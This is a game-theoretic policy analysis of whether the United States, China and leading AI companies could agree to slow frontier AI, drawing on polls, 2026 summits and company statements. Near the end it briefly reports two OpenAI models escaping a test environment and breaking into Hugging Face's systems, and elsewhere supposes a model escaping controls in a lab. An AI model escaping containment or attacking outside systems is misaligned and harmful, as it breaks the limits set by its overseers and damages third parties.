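Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence is becoming more plausible, partly because they read opinion polls as signs that people see losing control as increasingly harmful. In 2023, 43 per cent of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause, and 61 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity.

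Three polls from one year can't establish a trend. Later figures support the claim better, including the 63 per cent in the Politico poll and the 73 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll who worried that future AI might threaten human survival. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the size of any increase is uncertain. Some of the more recent evidence of support for a pause comes from an interested party, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on superintelligence and employs two of Roussel's co-authors. It found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

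A bigger difficulty is that their model uses the ratio between how bad losing control is and how good a safe win is, which an answer like "somewhat concerned" does not provide. The polls also cover only one of the two states, and the model needs data on both.

Fear of AI may even increase support for building it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China and the United States, asked about six military uses of AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They may have wanted their own country to have weapons that they feared others having. If officials react the same way, more alarm about AI could make them care more about winning as well as about keeping control.

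### Why answers may mislead

People may give the answer that sounds good. Few officials would tell an interviewer that they hope to race ahead while a rival holds back, so someone with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences may claim to want mutual restraint most. A claim to want restraint is therefore weaker evidence than an admission of preferring a race. Suppose an official who prefers a mutual race claims to want restraint half the time, while one who wants restraint says so 95 per cent of the time. If the two types are equally common, a claim to want restraint lowers the chance that the official prefers a race only from 50 to 34 per cent. If the official admits to preferring a race, that chance rises to 91 per cent.

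Parties may tailor their stated preferences to their audience. An American official whose president opposes slowing down may hide a preference for mutual restraint, and leaders who expect to negotiate may hide one to get better terms. Bargaining can therefore make a coordination failure look like a deadlock. Parties may also claim to prefer mutual restraint because they want to appear responsible, which can make a deadlock look like a coordination failure.

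Public opinion polls can't be used to measure the preferences of the people who decide on treaties. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast while President Trump was arguing against a slowdown on the grounds that slowing down might help China. Public opinion still affects what a government can get approved and the consequences it faces for breaking a promise.

A country also may not have a single ranking. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors, although a governing party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. Suppose three equally strong factions in a government rank three of the outcomes as follows.

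| Faction | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | CC | DC | DD |
| Dominance | DC | DD | CC |
| Growth | DD | CC | DC |

The growth faction wants the products of a race but fears that a lone lead would provoke a war. Two of the three factions prefer mutual restraint (CC) to a lone lead (DC), two prefer a lone lead to a mutual race (DD), and two prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so the government's majority preferences form a cycle. A direct vote between mutual restraint and a mutual race would favor the race, which indicates deadlock. But a leader could get a decision for mutual restraint by first holding a vote between a lone lead and a mutual race, which the lone lead would win, and then putting the lone lead against mutual restraint. Adding up the officials' answers would hide this cycle, so a survey should also report how each faction ranks the outcomes.

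### A better questionnaire

A survey designed to diagnose a missing standard would describe one standard in detail, such as a two-year limit on the size of training runs with inspections of large data centres. It would put the same questions to officials, legislators and advisers in both countries:

1. Would you prefer both countries to keep to this limit, or neither?
2. Would you prefer both to keep to it, or only the other country?
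3. If the other country ignored the limit, should yours keep to it?
4. How sure would you have to be that the other country was keeping to it before yours should?
5. Would you want your country to sign an agreement containing this limit?
6. How do you think officials in the other country would answer the first three questions?

Asking officials to choose between pairs of outcomes avoids a fault in rating scales, which can give two very bad outcomes the same rating even when an official thinks one is worse. Suppose an official values mutual restraint (CC) at 8, racing while the rival holds back (DC) at 5, a mutual race at −50 and holding back alone at −60. On a scale that stops at −10, the last two get the same rating. The formula would then imply that the official should hold back however unlikely the rival is to do so, when in fact the official should hold back only if the chance that the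 rival will do so is above 77 per cent. The fourth question asks for this threshold directly.

The first and fifth questions distinguish interest in restraint from confidence that both countries would comply with an agreement. The first assumes that they comply, while the fifth leaves the official to judge whether they would. The illustrative figures below are for the less willing country.

| Prefer that both comply | Would sign | Likely obstacle |
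|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | Deadlock over this limit |
| 75% | 30% | Doubts about compliance or the cost of inspection |
| 75% | 70% | Something outside the standard, such as the leader's own view or a dispute over terms |

To test how firm the answers are, the interviewers could vary the arguments that respondents read beforehand. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes such an experiment, in which some Americans read a case for staying ahead of China and others read about the dangers of an arms race. Such arguments can change people's answers considerably. In the America's New Majority Project poll, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership.

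People have most reason to lie about the second question, and a list experiment offers some protection against this. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three and a fourth, that their country would do best if it continued while its rival stopped. If the averages are 1.40 and 1.75, about 35 per cent agree with the fourth statement, and no individual has admitted it. The method needs many respondents, so it would work for surveying the public but hardly at all for a small circle of decision-makers. If individual counts typically vary by about 0.8 around the average, the margin of error is 10 percentage points with 500 people in each group and 31 with 50.

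Confidential interviews suit that circle better, especially if they include former officials, who no longer have a negotiating position to protect. But a rival won't be reassured by answers it can't see. An intermediary accepted by both governments could collect the answers in both countries and publish only the totals, on the same day. It could also compare each side's guesses on the sixth question with the other side's answers. If 70 per cent of officials in each country preferred mutual compliance, but each group guessed that only 25 per cent of the other did, the gap would be strong evidence of misperception, provided the officials had answered honestly about themselves.

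## The evidence on the United States and China

Until someone asks officials in both countries such questions, analysts have to rely on what the two governments have proposed, accepted and refused. That record supports a different diagnosis for each standard. Both governments seem to want warnings about AI accidents, but they are probably in deadlock over the speed of development.

### From Bletchley Park to Shenzhen

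In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of concern about advanced AI from a summit in Britain. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. On military AI, the United States endorsed the 2024 REAIM text and China refused, and both declined the next one, in A Coruña in 2026. Each has turned down a non-binding text that the other accepted, and a refusal may reflect the wording, the forum or the government of the day as much as a lasting interest.

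Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and an official Chinese summary both reported this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. When Xi met President Trump in October 2025, he named AI as an area for cooperation, but The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found it unclear how the White House had responded. The two leaders discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, though CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* judged that the summit had left AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room". By July, officials were arranging formal AI talks, according to the Washington Examiner's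 *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The American position on AI seemed inconsistent within a single week in September 2026. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Around the same time, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports both events. On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

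By 26 September both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version. According to the White House, the two countries also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua used "artificial intelligence".

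Trump told reporters that day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but no agreement on AI. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety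 cooperation* (2026).

On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what they would be or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

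### A diagnosis for each standard

| Standard | Furthest step by early December 2026 | In writing from both | Can outsiders check it? | Best-supported diagnosis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Both agreed to set up a channel | Yes | Only if an incident spreads or leaks | Mutual interest, with a cheating problem | High on the interest |
| No AI-made biological weapons | An American developer proposed a ban | No | Hardly, except by testing models | Mutual interest, with a likely terms dispute | Moderate |
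| Human control of nuclear use | Both affirmed it in 2024 | Yes | No | Mutual interest, perhaps Harmony | Fairly high |
| Human control of other military decisions | American officials reported an agreement | No | No | Cheating problem | Low |
| Shared testing standards | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | No | Partly, once a model is public | Terms dispute | Low |
| Pacing of frontier development | Trump refused; China made no specific offer | No | Partly, at large data centres | Deadlock | Moderate |

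### Warnings about accidents

On incident notification, one government made a proposal, the other accepted it, and the first did not back out. The West failed this test in 1955. Passing it is weaker evidence against deadlock here, because a warning channel demands little of either side and looks good at a summit. Suppose two governments with no interest in warnings would still get this far 40 per cent of the time, and two that wanted them would do so 90 per cent of the time. If the chance of deadlock was 50 per cent beforehand, the agreement lowers it to 31 per cent. Bessent's continued work on the channel after the summit lowers it further.

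Neither government has published the details that would make the channel useful. In September it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A government could therefore keep to the agreement while reporting almost nothing.

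It would often be tempted to. Suppose each country has one serious incident a year, and a prompt warning is worth 5 to the country that receives it but costs the sender 2 in embarrassment and exposed weaknesses. Each gets 3 a year if both give warnings and nothing if neither does. A country that hides its own incidents while receiving warnings gets 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and whether the promise holds depends on how often a hidden incident comes to light. If each side stops giving warnings for good once it catches the other hiding something, the promise holds at these yearly discount factors:

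| Share of hidden incidents that the other side discovers | Lowest discount factor at which both give warnings |
|---|---|
| All | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.57 |
| One in ten | 0.87 |

The channel is likely to work best for incidents that the other side would have found out about anyway. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign company's network, someone will probably discover it, so the agent's government loses little by reporting it first. A government could lose more by reporting that a model escaped its controls inside a closed laboratory, because the other side might otherwise never find out.

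### Biological weapons and military decisions

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He gave it as an example of a small agreement that every country could accept, and that governments could follow with ways to check each other's commitments. The United States and China already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids such weapons whatever tools people use to make them. Neither government would therefore give up anything new under a ban, and both would be safer if fewer terrorists could get expert help from a chatbot. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also saw more room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks than for a sweeping slowdown.

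The harder part is deciding what the ban would require of developers. Inspectors could not search every laboratory, but they could test whether a model gives dangerous help. If it does, a company that runs the model on its own computers can block the dangerous answers, but a company that publishes its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do, cannot recall the copies. A strict rule would therefore be harder on Chinese developers than on most American ones, and the two governments could agree on the ban but disagree about who should bear the burden.

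Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons may not require an agreement. A government that fears an accidental launch has reason to do it whatever its rival does, which would make this a case of Harmony. Still, the 2024 statement was the first time Beijing had said that humans should stay in charge, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

Other military decisions are different, because speed can win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. Each side might therefore want the other's machines to wait for human approval but not its own. Liao also warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within two seconds would still formally meet a requirement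 for human control.

Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" may start without them. The first could cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account mentions only human control of AI in general, so Beijing may not have accepted either version.

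A more ordinary military agreement has also moved slowly. In September the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Officials discussed it in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. But the governments were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

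### Common tests before release

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the new dialogue, but Xinhua's account of that meeting does not mention the dialogue or any exchange of test methods. Such an exchange would still fall well short of a standard, because a government can learn how its rival tests models without requiring anyone to use the same tests.

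If both governments do want a standard, they disagree about which forum should write it. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the new dialogue by welcoming talks with Washington and repeating that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. Trump is willing to talk to Beijing but rejects global rules.

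They may also disagree about what the tests should reward. Extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few rich companies, most of which sell closed models that outsiders cannot download. According to Roytburg, Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council about an attack on the company by OpenAI's models. His team tried to use closed American models for defense, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model. Beijing can cite evidence like this to argue that openness is a safety measure, while American developers can argue that releasing a model openly removes the last chance to stop misuse.

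This looks like the Battle of the Sexes, but the American government may not want any binding test. Like China, it declined the A Coruña declaration in February 2026, although that text was not binding. If the United States does not want a binding test, the two countries are in deadlock over testing standards, and the arguments about forums and openness hardly matter.

### Slowing the frontier

Neither government has proposed a limit on the speed of AI development, so no one has been able to see whether either would accept its own offer if compliance were verified. The remaining evidence is mostly the leaders' statements. Weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi has promised to keep AI under human control, but this does not commit China to slowing down, since a government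 can race while believing its systems are under control.

Some evidence suggests that a limit on the largest training runs would set China back less than it would the United States. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that China's advantage lay in its factories and many uses for AI rather than in building the largest model. Asia Times (2026), which quotes him, also reports allegations that Chinese firms train their models partly on the output of American ones. If they do, an American slowdown would slow them too. China would then gain less if only the United States held back, and might have more to gain from a joint limit, but no Chinese official has offered one on these grounds.

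One unwilling government is enough for a deadlock, so deadlock is usually more likely than either government being unwilling. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Washington prefers a race to a verified joint limit at 60 per cent, and the chance that Beijing does at 40 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is unwilling is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76 per cent. It could be as low as 60 per cent if the same evidence of danger would persuade both, or as high as 100 per cent if Beijing would accept a limit only in the circumstances that make Washington refuse, such as a large American lead. The estimates for each government are rough judgements, so confidence that there is a deadlock over pacing is only moderate.

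### The argument for a general deadlock

In March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that enforceable agreements were politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its training processes and to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

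Congress could restrain American companies by law, but only an agreement would also restrain Chinese ones, so the power to legislate does not fully explain why the United States would lack an incentive to agree. It lacks one only if it values Chinese restraint less than what it would give up in return. Trump's remarks about America's lead, made six months later, are better evidence that it does than Congress's power to pass a law.

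China's reason is that it does not want to be inspected, but it could still want the limits themselves. Coe and Vaynman's theory covers this kind of deadlock, and an inspection that revealed less could end it. Chinese developers already publish the weights of many leading models, so Beijing would mainly be protecting unreleased models, training methods and its stock of chips. Wilkinson and colleagues add that rivals cannot trust each other to limit military AI, which is a trust problem or a cheating problem rather than a deadlock in the strict sense.

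Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. They point to the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis by drafting treaties in advance and setting up private channels like the telephone links of the Cold War.

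Six months later, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel of that kind, although no global catastrophe had occurred. The argument allows for limited cooperation in narrow areas, so this does not refute it. Smaller shocks may have helped. KJZZ links Trump's announcement of joint guardrails to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But his party had also done badly in midterm elections since September, and voters of both parties had turned against new data centres, so the outages may not be why he changed his position.

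A crisis could also make agreement harder. Wilkinson and colleagues call the world's response to COVID-19 disjointed and warn that people may misattribute an AI disaster. If Washington blamed a Chinese model, American officials would have a stronger argument for staying ahead. To end a deadlock over pacing, each government would have to conclude from the crisis that its own racing was dangerous too.

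### What the private talks add

The evidence for missed gains comes mainly from what officials did while their leaders talked about winning. The American side proposed the notification mechanism in the same week that Trump attacked global regulation. Roytburg saw this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. A Chinese commentary from Fudan University (2026), published after the May summit, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

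The United States and China share an interest in incident warnings that was not apparent from their speeches. The same may be true of testing and biological weapons, which officials have barely begun to discuss. But the private talks are poor evidence about pacing. Nobody has reported that officials discussed a limit on development, and a government can want to hear about its rival's accidents because it expects both countries to keep racing.

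The warning channel is also unlikely to build much trust, because even a government planning to exploit its rival could easily agree to it. An agreement to let the other side's experts test a model before its release would say more about a government's intentions, because it would expose something that such a government would want to hide.

### Why Washington refuses

Trump's refusal to slow down could reflect a real preference, a bargaining position or distrust of China. Each explanation would call for a different response and should lead him to behave differently.

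Trump's words best fit a real preference. His reason is that America is ahead, and he gave a similar one in July, when he said that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". An official who wanted to look responsible would have said that America would slow down if China did. But Trump may also have been saying what voters like to hear, since most of them want their country to lead in AI. He was also talking about both speed ("brakes") and sharing technology ("I'm not looking to open it up"). A government could refuse to share anything yet accept a limit that didn't require it to reveal its secrets.

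If the refusal were a bargaining position, Trump would presumably say what he wanted in return. The reported demands on AI have instead come from Xi, who wants looser controls on chips. Trump moved from leaving AI alone to promising joint guardrails within two months, without any reported Chinese concession on the subject. He may still be holding out for something in trade, where the two governments bargain constantly. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the administration was open to "potentially bargain and make a deal of some kind", but he was describing relations with China in general.

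A government that refuses a limit out of distrust should say that it would accept one if it could be sure the other side would too. American leaders have not said this about pacing. Bessent does distrust Beijing. He warned in November against illusions about the differences between the two countries and later called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But that argument for keeping the lead would apply even if China kept its promises.

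Distrust is easier to find on the Chinese side. Before the September talks, Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted that they would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no concession on export controls. Chen also thought that Trump was seeking talks because of the midterm elections and that American efforts to contain China would become more obvious after them. The first prediction was close to the truth, and the second was half right. Washington tightened its chip controls after the vote, but Trump also announced the joint guardrails then, which a purely electoral tactic would not explain.

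A real preference is therefore the most likely explanation for the refusal to slow down, though the other two play a smaller part. The evidence on milder guardrails is more mixed, because Trump's position changed so quickly. The next summit of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December, will be an early test. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If both governments published written guardrails, that would be evidence of real interest. Another unexplained announcement would be weak evidence, because a president who wanted only the headline would be nearly as likely to make one.

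### How chip controls change the bargain

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls already slow China but not the United States, so they make an unregulated race more attractive to the US government.

Suppose a joint limit on development is worth 6 to each country and a race without chip controls is worth 5 to each, so both prefer the limit. Now suppose chip controls raise the value of the race to 7 for the United States and lower it to 3 for China. The United States now prefers the race, and the two are in deadlock, although China wants the limit more than before. China could still win American consent by offering something in return. It restricted its exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, in response to American tariffs, and the United States wants the shipments restored. If restoring them were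 worth 2 to the United States and lowered China's payoff by 1, a deal combining the limit with restored shipments would be worth 8 to the United States and 5 to China. Both would then prefer the deal to the race.

Trading chips for restraint is harder. China would use better chips for the development that the agreement was meant to limit, so Washington would need strong verification before it gave up its controls. The offer may also be losing value. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent reports few orders for it because China is trying to build its own chips. Trump has said he would accept selling China no chips.

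The controls also complicate inspection. According to Asia Times, Chinese companies have imported Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies, and trained models in data centres in South-East Asia. An inspector who counted a company's chips to check a training limit could also find evidence that the company had broken American export rules. Beijing would therefore have reason to refuse the count even if it intended to keep to the limit.

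On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The same officials therefore wanted both to hold China back and to hear about its accidents, rather than one department undermining another's diplomacy.

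Despite the dispute, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety three days later, so China has not so far made the mildest measures depend on chips, though it could later. The first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If the trade talks broke down, the AI talks might stop too.

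### What other countries could change

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. One founding member, Pakistan, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The organisation lets China develop rules without American consent and gives it a larger group that would support them, but it gives the United States no reason to slow down. The organisation could strengthen China's bargaining position in a dispute over testing standards, or split the world between two sets of rules, as happened with genetically modified food.

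Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into one agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants leaders to adopt it at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes a plan that few people can yet define. One source familiar with the discussions compared the approach to the "coalition of the willing", the group of countries that support Ukraine, which has worked for almost two years on a security arrangement that is not yet in place.

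A coalition could help most where the United States and China want a rule but disagree about its terms. Both might accept a third country's text more easily than a rival's, and the G20 offers an alternative to both the bilateral forum that Washington prefers and the United Nations. Adding members could also reduce worries about relative gains, if Snidal is right that relative gains matter less among many competitors. Other countries have less influence over pacing because they do not lead the race. They could make racing less profitable by refusing to buy models that have not passed independent checks, but Wilkinson and colleagues found that middle powers had become less willing to regulate strictly because they feared losing access to the technology.

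Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who as prime minister brought the G20 together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Those governments had just seen the damage that failed regulation could do, which supports Chatham House's argument about crises. Burnham will probably avoid any substantial step in Miami, where he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump, and begin with private talks. The compact's four subjects would require different commitments, so the negotiations could show where the two powers' shared interests end. Disclosure of incidents should be the easiest clause for both to sign, since they have already agreed to it with each other. If they also accepted independent checks of their most advanced models, the case for a general deadlock would be much weaker.

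## The evidence on AI developers

In the summer of 2026, several leading AI companies asked for a way to slow frontier AI development, which President Trump refuses. If they mean it, they share an interest in restraint and mainly lack a way to enforce it. But competitors can have other reasons to praise restraint, so an analyst has to compare what they say with what restraint would make them give up.

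### Five factors behind a company's choice

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which companies can do while competing on everything else. One factor is the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating (*p* in the table), and the other four are payoffs.

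| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Outsiders confirm that the rival is testing its models |
| Shared upside | CC rises | Customers pay more when all models are well tested |
| Low exposure | CD rises | A government compensates a company that delays alone |
| Low advantage | DC falls | Customers desert a company that skips tests its rival has done |
| Shared downside | DD falls | New evidence shows that a race is likely to end in disaster |

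The Stag Hunt formula shows how the factors combine. Suppose DC is worth 7, CC 6, DD 3 and CD 0. Trust alone then doesn't lead a company to cooperate, because even if it is certain its rival will cooperate, it gets 7 from defecting and 6 from cooperating. If angry customers reduce DC to 4, the company cooperates when *p* is above 60 per cent. If compensation also raises CD to 2, it cooperates when *p* is above 33 per cent.

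Only shared upside and shared downside affect whether a company prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. The other three factors can make companies comply with an agreement. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, mostly assumed that companies prefer restraint, writing that they believed many AI companies would prefer risks closer to the level that is best for society.

### What the companies offered in 2026

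On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, and warned that AI might become able to design its own successors. Anthropic also made a conditional offer, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and this could be reliably verified. An agreement to slow down or pause would have to cover companies in several countries and specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

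An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have tied pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's offer implies that it prefers CC to DD. The company also wrote that pausing alone would accomplish much less, since this would only change who leads. It called the incentive to cheat "enormous", because whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead. If that incentive applies to Anthropic as well as its rivals, the company has described a cheating problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made the same diagnosis because everyone may be safer slowing down together but a company that slows alone risks defeat, though those two facts would fit a Stag Hunt equally well.

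On 28 July employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not propose a limit, set a date or ask any company to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

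Support varied between companies. A count quoted by thezvi, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. In a launch-day copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*), 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing.

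A signature did not necessarily mean support for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought planning was better than panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

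The statements became more specific in September. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He also wanted governments to make companies' own safety frameworks mandatory and have outside auditors enforce them. But he saw one strong argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, the need to build defences against dangerous AI. A company that gave this argument enough weight would rather race than accept a joint limit.

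A few days later OpenAI asked Congress to pass common rules by the end of December, with mandatory tests, independent evaluations and incident reports (StartupCafe, *OpenAI ia în calcul încetinirea dezvoltării inteligenţei artificiale*). At a meeting that week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other companies, though some might refuse (Ghaffary and Metz, *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*).

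On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-step plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, the leading companies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then cooperate internationally. Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out.

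Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the first step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed a variation of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). The four leaders therefore supported the general idea but had not accepted a common limit on speed.

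Altman had said in July that pacing was in "everyone's interest". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. In a Wall Street Journal article that Semafor summarises, he argued that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions" and said he was surprised by how much doom there was in the debate. Zuckerberg's view matters more than his chief scientist's signature, because he controls the company.

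If each of five developers were 80 per cent likely to want a particular limit, and their views were independent, the chance that all five wanted it would be 33 per cent. The others could adopt the limit without Meta if Meta were too far behind to catch up during a slowdown, but not if Meta could use the slowdown to take the lead.

### The pause at OpenAI

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its training. In September, OpenAI said it had slowed parts of model development and paused some internal training because of safety concerns.

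The pause seems to have been narrow. According to Nolan, OpenAI shut down and encrypted one of the two models, a research prototype it had never meant to release. Kahn reports that by mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. By early September the company was releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

A company whose model has just attacked an outside business has good reason to stop that model whatever its rivals do, so OpenAI may have been in Harmony for that one model. The pause shows that OpenAI will give up some work when the danger is obvious and it would be blamed, but is only weak evidence that it would accept a broader limit.

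### Promises that depend on rivals

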